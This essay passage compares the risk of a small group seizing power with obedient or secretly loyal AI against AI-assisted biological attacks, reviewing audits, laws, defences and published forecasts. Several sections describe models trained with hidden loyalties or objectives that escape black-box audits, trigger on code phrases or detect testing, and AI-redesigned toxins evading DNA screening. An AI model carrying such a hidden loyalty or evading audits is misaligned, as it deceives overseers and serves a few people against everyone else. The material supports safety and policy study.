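Strengthening institutions such as courts and the press would help a great deal against an executive coup. When the government banned Anthropic's products in 2026, the company could already challenge the ban in court, and a judge in San Francisco ruled in its favour about five months later. Without technical help, these institutions would be almost useless against a model with a secret loyalty, because no judge or reporter can tell whom a model serves by reading its weights.

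The other difficulty is speed. Hadshar told Qureshi that checks and balances evolved over centuries for people working at human speed, and may not carry over to AI. Five months is quick for a court, but a president with obedient AI officials could do a lot in that time. Hadshar would prefer to strengthen the old institutions by giving legislators, judges and investigative journalists the best AI, along with tools for checking facts and making forecasts. She considers this more robust than audits for secret loyalties because it would help against several routes to power.

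If she is right, the small number of specialists matters less than it seems, because a few dozen who taught legislative staff and court clerks how to question an AI system might achieve more than a few hundred working on their own.

### What could prevent a seizure of power?

An audit for secret loyalties checks whether a model serves someone it shouldn't. The best evidence that audits can work comes from *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), in which Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to investigate it. Three teams discovered the aim. The team that failed was the only one without access to the model's weights or training data, so it had to rely on talking to the model.

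Kwon and colleagues (2026) report in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* that people can already train simple secret loyalties into open-weight models in ways that escape "black-box" audits, in which the auditor sees only a model's inputs and outputs. But they think defenders have an advantage, because a secret loyalty has to favour someone in particular. An auditor could make the same request on behalf of a hundred different politicians and check whether the model helps one of them more.

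How well testing would work depends on the kind of loyalty. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* explains that some would take effect only after a specific trigger, such as a code phrase, while others would leave the model to judge when and how to help. A tester might never try the code phrase. A model that uses its own judgement has more chances to act on its loyalty, and so to reveal it, but it may also detect that it is being tested.

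Audits therefore need full access, which the person with the most to hide may control. Even an honest audit covers only the version the auditors saw. Longview Philanthropy suggests recording a "hash" of the weights with an independent registry. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it would change if even one weight changed. An army could then check that the model it received was the one that passed the audit, although the hash would not show whether the auditors had missed anything.

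Davidson and colleagues want AI companies' security rules to apply to senior executives too. This could mean that nobody can act alone to retrain a model or use an unrestricted one, and that the system keeps a log that the chief executive can't delete. The United States has long required two people to be present when anyone handles a nuclear weapon, so organisations can work under such rules. It is unknown whether a company's security staff would enforce them against their own chief executive.

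Davidson and colleagues propose that no single person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup. But a small force may be enough. Sixty troops deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and 80,000 Hours cites a count of ten soldiers in Ghana's 1981 coup. The United States is much harder to capture than either country was, but no one knows how much military AI one person could safely control there. Requiring several people to approve any domestic deployment would avoid the need to set that limit. De Bruin's work on divided armies of human soldiers gives some indirect support for buying military AI from several suppliers.

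Whistleblower protection and transparency have the longest record, since insiders and reporters have exposed many abuses. But whistleblowing depends on insiders, and a company that replaces 90% of its researchers with AI also loses 90% of the people who might have reported a plot. Whistleblower protection will therefore be most useful in the next few years. After that, outsiders would have to rely on logs and on rules that force companies to disclose what their systems can do.

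Nobody has tested any of these measures against a real attempt to seize power with AI. Only audits have been through anything like a trial, and nobody in that trial tried to obstruct the auditors.

### What could prevent or contain a biological attack?

Defences against disease have better evidence, mainly because natural outbreaks keep testing them.

Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with the sequences of dangerous pathogens and refuse suspicious ones. In a test reported in 2024, Esvelt and two colleagues at MIT ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them. The FBI knew about the test, and the orders were disguised in simple ways. In 2025 researchers at Microsoft found that AI could redesign toxins so that screening software failed to recognise them. They worked with suppliers on an update, which caught about 97% of the redesigned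 versions most likely to work. Screening can therefore be made quite accurate, but an attacker needs only one supplier that doesn't screen properly.

An attack that gets past screening might still be caught early. Most disease surveillance looks for listed pathogens, and an engineered one might match nothing on the list. SecureBio instead reads all the genetic material in samples of wastewater and nasal swabs. SecureBio says in *Building a three day early warning* that it has shown this kind of detection works, but not yet that it can be fast enough to provide meaningful protection. With $17.2 million from the OpenAI Foundation, it hopes to cut the time from sample to result from fourteen days to three.

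Those eleven days could matter a lot, because if infections doubled every three days, there would be nearly 13 times as many by the end. But early warning saves lives only if someone acts on it, and SecureBio says that protecting a whole country would take significantly more money and effort.

Protective equipment works against viruses nobody has seen before. An N95 respirator must block at least 95% of the particles in a standard test, whatever they are made of. But people wear respirators badly or not at all, and stocks run out. Air cleaning requires less effort from people. In a 2022 experiment in a room-sized chamber, lamps that emit a type of ultraviolet light called far-UVC reduced live airborne bacteria by about 98%. Researchers have much less evidence on how many infections the lamps would prevent in schools and offices.

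Vaccines have the strongest evidence. Researchers at Imperial College London estimated that Covid vaccines prevented at least 14 million deaths in their first year of use. Moderna designed its vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but vaccination outside trials didn't begin in Britain and the United States until December. A fast-spreading engineered virus could do most of its damage in those eleven months, so the remaining work is to speed up testing and manufacturing. An attacker could also try to design a virus that existing vaccines don't stop, which is a reason to pay for respirators and clean air as well.

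These measures would also help in a natural pandemic. Work on power concentration has a side benefit too, because an audit that can find a loyalty that a chief executive planted in an AI may also find an aim that the AI developed by accident.

### Do the new checks of 2026 cover the people in charge?

Outsiders gained a new kind of access to AI companies in late 2026. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, would have access similar to that of Anthropic employees. Anthropic compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. It can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. A month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with four groups, including METR. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can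 redact confidential information and ask for delays.

A chief executive who wanted to plant a secret loyalty at Anthropic would now have to hide it from six more people, whom he could not fire because they work for METR. He could ask them to leave, but that would attract attention. At OpenAI, the protection would depend more on the scope of the assessment, because an assessor who had agreed to examine a model's behaviour might have no right to ask what an executive was doing with a private copy. Unlike bank examiners, who have legal authority, these assessors are there because the companies invited them. The Pentagon and the White House have no equivalent assessors.

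State laws are harder for a company to abandon. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

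SB 53 covers terrorism much better than a coup. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. A bloodless seizure of the government with obedient AI would not obviously count. The law also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so it would not cover a president with a legal argument for each step.

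Parts of the law could still help by accident. Developers must describe how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes, including by insiders, but a chief executive might authorise the change. The law also protects employees who report dangers to public safety, but that protection is tied to the same definition of catastrophic risk, so an engineer who discovered a secret loyalty might not be sure it applied.

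More work on the Illinois audits may reduce risk the most. Auditors who judge a company against its own published framework will look for secret loyalties only if the framework mentions them. A company could add that in a paragraph, and persuading one to do so would take far less work than building a new detection network. But no state can send auditors into a federal agency, so even a much better state law would leave oversight of a president's own AI systems to Congress and the federal courts.

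### Could the work make things worse?

80,000 Hours calls the prevention of power concentration "a bit of a minefield". Publicity might give ambitious people the idea of seizing power. It might also start a scramble in which leaders who don't want to rule alone try to seize power because they think a rival is about to.

The first worry is probably the smaller one. A chief executive with a million capable AI planners would not need to read a published report to realize that he could use them. But details are riskier than the general idea, so 80,000 Hours prefers work on audits and transparency to detailed accounts of how a plot could succeed. A scramble is harder to avoid, because any warning that persuades the public will also reach the people it is about. Davidson and colleagues hope to make use of this. Few leaders can be sure that they would win, so most have a reason to accept rules that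 bind everybody, provided they do so before anyone is clearly ahead.

Restraining companies can also strengthen the government, as Hadshar warned. A president who controlled the inspectors of every training run could order a model to be made secretly loyal to him. Longview Philanthropy warns applicants that tools for verifying models could help a state control what companies train. Suppose an inspection regime cut the chance of a takeover by a company from 4% to 1% but raised the chance of one by the government from 4% to 6%. The total would fall only from 8% to 7%, because the added risk from the government would cancel two-thirds of the reduction in risk from companies. Giving the inspectors' findings to a court and to both parties in the legislature might preserve more of that reduction.

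Since a ruler may remove safeguards on his way to power, safeguards that are hard to undo reduce risk more than promises do. For example, if each of an army's weapons needs approval from two commanders to operate, a president would have to replace the entire stock to remove that requirement, which would take much longer than cancelling a policy on military AI.

Biosecurity has similar problems. When a study shows how to get past DNA screening, attackers also learn that it is possible. AI companies might relax their safeguards if they thought the public was well protected.

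### How much more could each field use?

Because of these dangers, 80,000 Hours advises most people to keep power concentration in mind in their existing jobs, and to work on it directly only if they are well placed to do so. This advice is unusual for a problem in its highest-priority group, and suggests that the field lacks good projects and experienced people more than it lacks donors. Forty specialists at $300,000 each would cost $12 million a year, which one large donor could easily pay. If the field suddenly received $500 million, it would have to train people before it could spend most of the money.

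Biosecurity could use that much soon. SecureBio needs $17.2 million just to show that its system can be fast enough, and stockpiling respirators for every essential worker in a large country would cost far more. The extra money would also buy measures known to work to some degree.

The next $10–20 million would probably reduce risk most if spent on power concentration, especially on audits with full access and on technical staff for courts and legislatures. Few people are doing either, and an early result could influence how companies and armies build their systems. The next several hundred million would probably do more good in biosecurity, even for a donor who thinks a dictator is the greater danger. For an individual choosing what to work on, skills may matter more than these funding estimates. A virologist's training would be of little use in work on military procurement rules. An engineer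 who runs security at an AI company could do more about secret loyalties than almost anyone outside it.

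## Which assumptions decide the ranking?

Neglect affects where to give, but the ranking depends only on how likely each catastrophe is and how much it would destroy. Power concentration outranks misuse if

P(concentration) × L(concentration) > P(misuse) × L(misuse)

Each P is the probability that the catastrophe happens in a given period, such as the rest of this century, if AI is obedient. Each L is the average share of long-run value that the world would lose if the catastrophe happened. In the example below, misuse means an AI-assisted attack that kills at least a million people, and power concentration means a small group taking unchecked control of the United States.

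Suppose, using invented numbers, that misuse has a 10% chance of happening and would destroy an average of 2% of long-run value. This could be because one such attack in fifty kills everyone and the others do no permanent damage. The expected loss is then 0.2% of long-run value. If power concentration has a 3% chance of happening and an average loss of 30%, its expected loss is 0.9%, or 4.5 times as much.

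The ranking reverses if the average loss from concentration, L, falls below about 6.7%, or if the probability of concentration falls below about 0.67%. Because L is an average, a reader can think a seizure of power would probably do no lasting harm and still rank it first. For example, an 80% chance of no lasting loss and a 20% chance of losing half of everything give an average loss of 10%, which is above the 6.7% threshold.

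The 0.2% for misuse matters just as much. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, specialists put the extinction risk from engineered diseases at 1%, and superforecasters put it at 0.01%. If misuse were given the specialists' figure, it would rank slightly ahead of concentration. With the superforecasters' figure, the risk from concentration would be 90 times as large as the risk from misuse. Both estimates cover more than terrorism.

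### Counting only deaths this century

Some people would rather not base the ranking on guesses about the far future. If they count only deaths before 2100, it no longer matters whether a regime would last a million years. They can then compare the average number of people an attack would kill, including the very worst attacks, with the number a new regime would kill through repression, famine and war, minus any lives it would save, for example by preventing a war between great powers.

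If the probabilities stay the same, but one attack in 50 kills all 8 billion people and the other 49 each kill 2.5 million, like the epidemic Righetti modelled, then the average attack kills about 162 million. A 10% chance of an attack therefore gives about 16 million expected deaths. Concentration has only a 3% chance, so the regime would have to kill about 540 million people on average to match that.

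If one American dictatorship in ten killed a quarter of the population, as the Khmer Rouge did in Cambodia, and the other nine killed nobody, the average would be 8.5 million deaths per dictatorship. Multiplying by the probability of a dictatorship gives about 255,000 expected deaths. Misuse would cause more than 60 times as many, although concentration ranked first when the same probabilities were used to compare long-run value.

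Nearly all the expected deaths from misuse come from the one attack in fifty that kills everyone. If every attack killed 2.5 million people instead, misuse would have 250,000 expected deaths, almost the same number as concentration. So the ranking depends on how likely extinction is, even for someone who ignores the far future.

### What probabilities have people published?

Few people have published a probability for an AI-enabled coup, and the published figures are guesses. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments (with Tom Davidson)* (July 2025), Davidson put the risk in the United States over the next 30 years at "10% or something". He thought existing political trends would give perhaps 2% without AI. He said there was also a risk in the next five years but gave no number.

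A month later he told AXRP that the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States was 10%, this time without a time span, and called the figure "very made up". He thought some of the necessary steps were likely, such as a few companies controlling the best AI and their leaders wanting more influence. He thought it less likely than not that an executive would do something as extreme as planting a secret loyalty, and also less likely than not that the plot would then work. If each of these two steps has a 40% chance, the chance of both is 16%. He then wondered whether his total should be higher, since a president might succeed where a company failed. If each route had an independent 10% chance, the total would be 19%.

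Neither of his figures is conditional on AI being obedient. The AI Futures Project's range of 2% to 20% comes closer, because it is conditional on AI takeover not happening first, but it covers only chief executives.

Larger groups have forecast related events. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts estimated in May and June 2026 how many of the world's ten largest economies would be authoritarian by 2040. China and Russia are already authoritarian. will_aldred (2024) asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus *Five years after AGI, will an AI company be a military power?*, and 59 had answered by late 2025. Saeri and colleagues also asked in their Delphi survey what would happen if governments and companies made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

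| Source | Event | Period | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, July 2025 | AI-enabled coup in the United States | 30 years | About 10% |
| Davidson, August 2025 | AI-enabled coup in the United States | None given | 10% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | At least two of the eight democracies in the top ten turn authoritarian, if AI progress is rapid | By 2040 | About 25% |
| Saeri and colleagues | Power centralization causes a catastrophe | 2025–2030 | 18%, or 11% with practical efforts |
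| will_aldred | An AI company is a military power | Five years after AGI | 6% |

These figures measure different things. A democracy can turn authoritarian without a coup and without much help from AI, and a company with its own armed force might still obey the government. In the Delphi survey, a catastrophe could be $100 billion in economic damage. Assuming the same practical efforts, the experts in that survey put the risk from weapons and cyberattacks at 12%, so the two risks remain about as close as before.

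Forecasts for misuse also depend on which events are counted. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event by 2050 that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. They thought the most likely causes were cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure, followed by deliberate weaponization. Assuming rapid AI progress, they gave a 5% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2050 that killed more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Neither figure can be used as P(misuse), because the first includes infrastructure errors and the second includes AI takeover.

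Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* excludes AI takeover and reaches a different ranking, with war first. It rates the plausibility of a permanent, expanding totalitarian regime as low, because totalitarian states are rare, and calls bioweapons and cyberattacks uniquely concerning in the near term. It includes terrorism under "decay", a broader category that it considers highly plausible but less likely to end in permanent catastrophe. Martin based the ratings on scores of 1 to 10 assigned by intuition, so they are no firmer than Davidson's guesses.

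The ranking can also depend on the period considered. Davidson expects coup risk to rise and then fall, because a country that automated its army and government safely could become much harder to overthrow than any country today. But terrorists could keep trying, and an annual risk of 0.14% adds up to about 10% over 75 years and keeps growing after that.

A forecast that covers a short period can miss a seizure of power that can no longer realistically be stopped. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that an elected leader might need ten years to gain absolute power but only four to reach the point where nobody could realistically stop them. The country would still count as a democracy at the end of a five-year forecast.

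### How far does AI surpass experts?

Better AI raises both risks. In the Forecasting Research Institute's slow-progress scenario, where AI is a capable assistant, experts put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe killing a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2%. In the rapid scenario, where AI matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work, they put it at 10%. In their general forecast, they expected the number of authoritarian states among the top ten economies to stay about the same, and they saw a serious risk of an increase only with rapid progress.

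The ranking depends on which kinds of expert AI surpasses first. Davidson said on the AXRP podcast in 2025 that he expected strategic planning to arrive later than coding and mathematics, because it is hard to give a model quick feedback on whether a political plan worked. If AI becomes excellent at virology while it is still mediocre at political strategy, terrorists may benefit before people plotting to seize power do.

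This matters less for a president with an obedient army, who needs machines that can do a soldier's job more than he needs political advice.

### How large and lasting is the leader's advantage?

The 30% loss in the example depends on how likely a coup in the United States is to lead to lasting control of the world. It is the product of three assumed figures: a 50% chance that the coup leads to world control, a 75% chance that such a regime becomes permanent, and an 80% loss of the future's value if it does. If foreign rivals stayed close enough to cut the chance of world control to 10%, the average loss would be 6%, and misuse would be the slightly larger risk.

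Davidson told 80,000 Hours that anyone who wanted to rule the world might do best to seize the United States first. He cited Carl Shulman's observation that the British Empire's share of world output grew from 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900. The United States already has about 25%. If US output grew as much relative to the rest of the world's as Britain's did, the US share would reach about 74%.

He thinks a dictator would be more likely than a democratic government to use such an advantage to dominate other countries. American companies now compete to sell AI abroad, which keeps prices down, and many Americans value their allies. A dictator could order every company to charge foreigners as much as possible, or refuse to sell to them.

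Within a country, a second company with equally good AI would make a secret plot much harder. Davidson points out that if one company's AI is secretly loyal to its chief executive, there is little reason to expect a rival's AI to be secretly loyal to anyone. If each company independently had a 5% chance of such a plot, the chance that both had one would be 0.25%, and even then the two plotters would probably be working against each other.

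### How freely do dangerous models spread?

Davidson's ranking assumes that the most dangerous systems can be kept away from the few people who want to kill everyone. He told AXRP that this doesn't seem very hard, but that it might eventually require a ban on open-source models. A ban might never be necessary if closed models stay far enough ahead of open ones for defences to be ready in time.

If those defences came late, an attack could become several times more likely, though wide access would also make a seizure of power somewhat less likely. Keeping models closed wouldn't remove all of the danger, because using AI to speed up ordinary biology adds to the published knowledge a hostile scientist can use, even if every model refuses to help him.

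The table changes the numbers in the example to fit these assumptions. All of them are illustrative.

| Assumption | Concentration | Misuse | Concentration ÷ misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 3% × 30% = 0.9% | 10% × 2% = 0.2% | 4.5 |
| AI surpasses experts in biology but not in politics or combat | 0.5% × 30% = 0.15% | 10% × 2% = 0.2% | 0.75 |
| AI far surpasses experts in everything | 9% × 40% = 3.6% | 30% × 4% = 1.2% | 3 |
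| Foreign rivals stay close to the leader | 3% × 6% = 0.18% | 10% × 2% = 0.2% | 0.9 |
| Anyone can download dangerous models | 2% × 30% = 0.6% | 30% × 4% = 1.2% | 0.5 |

Power concentration remains the leading risk if AI far surpasses experts in everything, even though the risk from misuse becomes six times as large. It loses first place if AI is useful mainly to biologists, if no country gets far ahead, or if everyone has the dangerous models. All three conditions were partly true in late 2026. AI was more capable in virology than in political strategy, several companies were competing for the lead, and the best open-weight model was about three months behind the leading models. People who rank concentration first are therefore mostly making a prediction about more advanced AI.

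### How much does the far future count?

Most people care about both the far future and the people alive now. Suppose we rank the risks by a weighted average of the expected share of long-run value lost and the expected share of humanity killed this century. In the original example, concentration scores 0.9% on the first measure and about 0.003% on the second, while misuse scores about 0.2% on both. Concentration ranks higher if the first measure gets more than about 22% of the weight.

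This leaves out the loss of freedom, which would lower the threshold. Believing that a human ruler would eventually do something good with the future would raise it.

The weight also affects how much a particular coup matters. From what Davidson calls a "hard-nosed, longtermist" point of view, a coup in a weak country matters much less, because that country would probably never control much of the future. But for its people, the coup could be as terrible as one in the United States.

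### How does one risk change the other?

The formula treats the two risks as separate, but an attack could give a government an excuse for emergency rule. Suppose the chance of concentration is 2.5% without an attack and 7.5% with one. If the chance of an attack is 10%, the overall chance of concentration is still 3%, but preventing all attacks would now reduce it to 2.5%. That would save 0.2% of long-run value directly and another 0.15% by preventing seizures of power, for a total of 0.35%. Preventing concentration would still save 0.9%, so its advantage over preventing attacks would fall from 4.5 times to about 2.6 times.

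Governments may restrict AI before a major attack happens. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Some also expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. Such rules could prevent attacks, but they could also leave fewer people with access to the best AI. In a version Martin describes, a government introduces surveillance that it really needs to stop rogue actors, then gradually uses it for other purposes.

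Rapid AI progress could also bring both catastrophes closer. Saeri and colleagues think catastrophes from different AI risks are probably correlated, though they did not ask experts for the chance of more than one happening.

A secure monopoly on advanced AI could work in the other direction by suppressing attacks. Suppose the average attack destroys 2% of long-run value, and a monopoly cuts the chance of an attack from 10% to 2% but raises the chance of concentration from 3% to 5%. It would save 0.16% of long-run value from misuse and lose 0.6% to concentration. The monopoly would be worth having only if it raised the chance of concentration by less than about half a percentage point. If the average attack destroyed 20% of long-run value, the monopoly would save 1.6% and still lose 0.6%, so even someone who feared a dictator might accept it.
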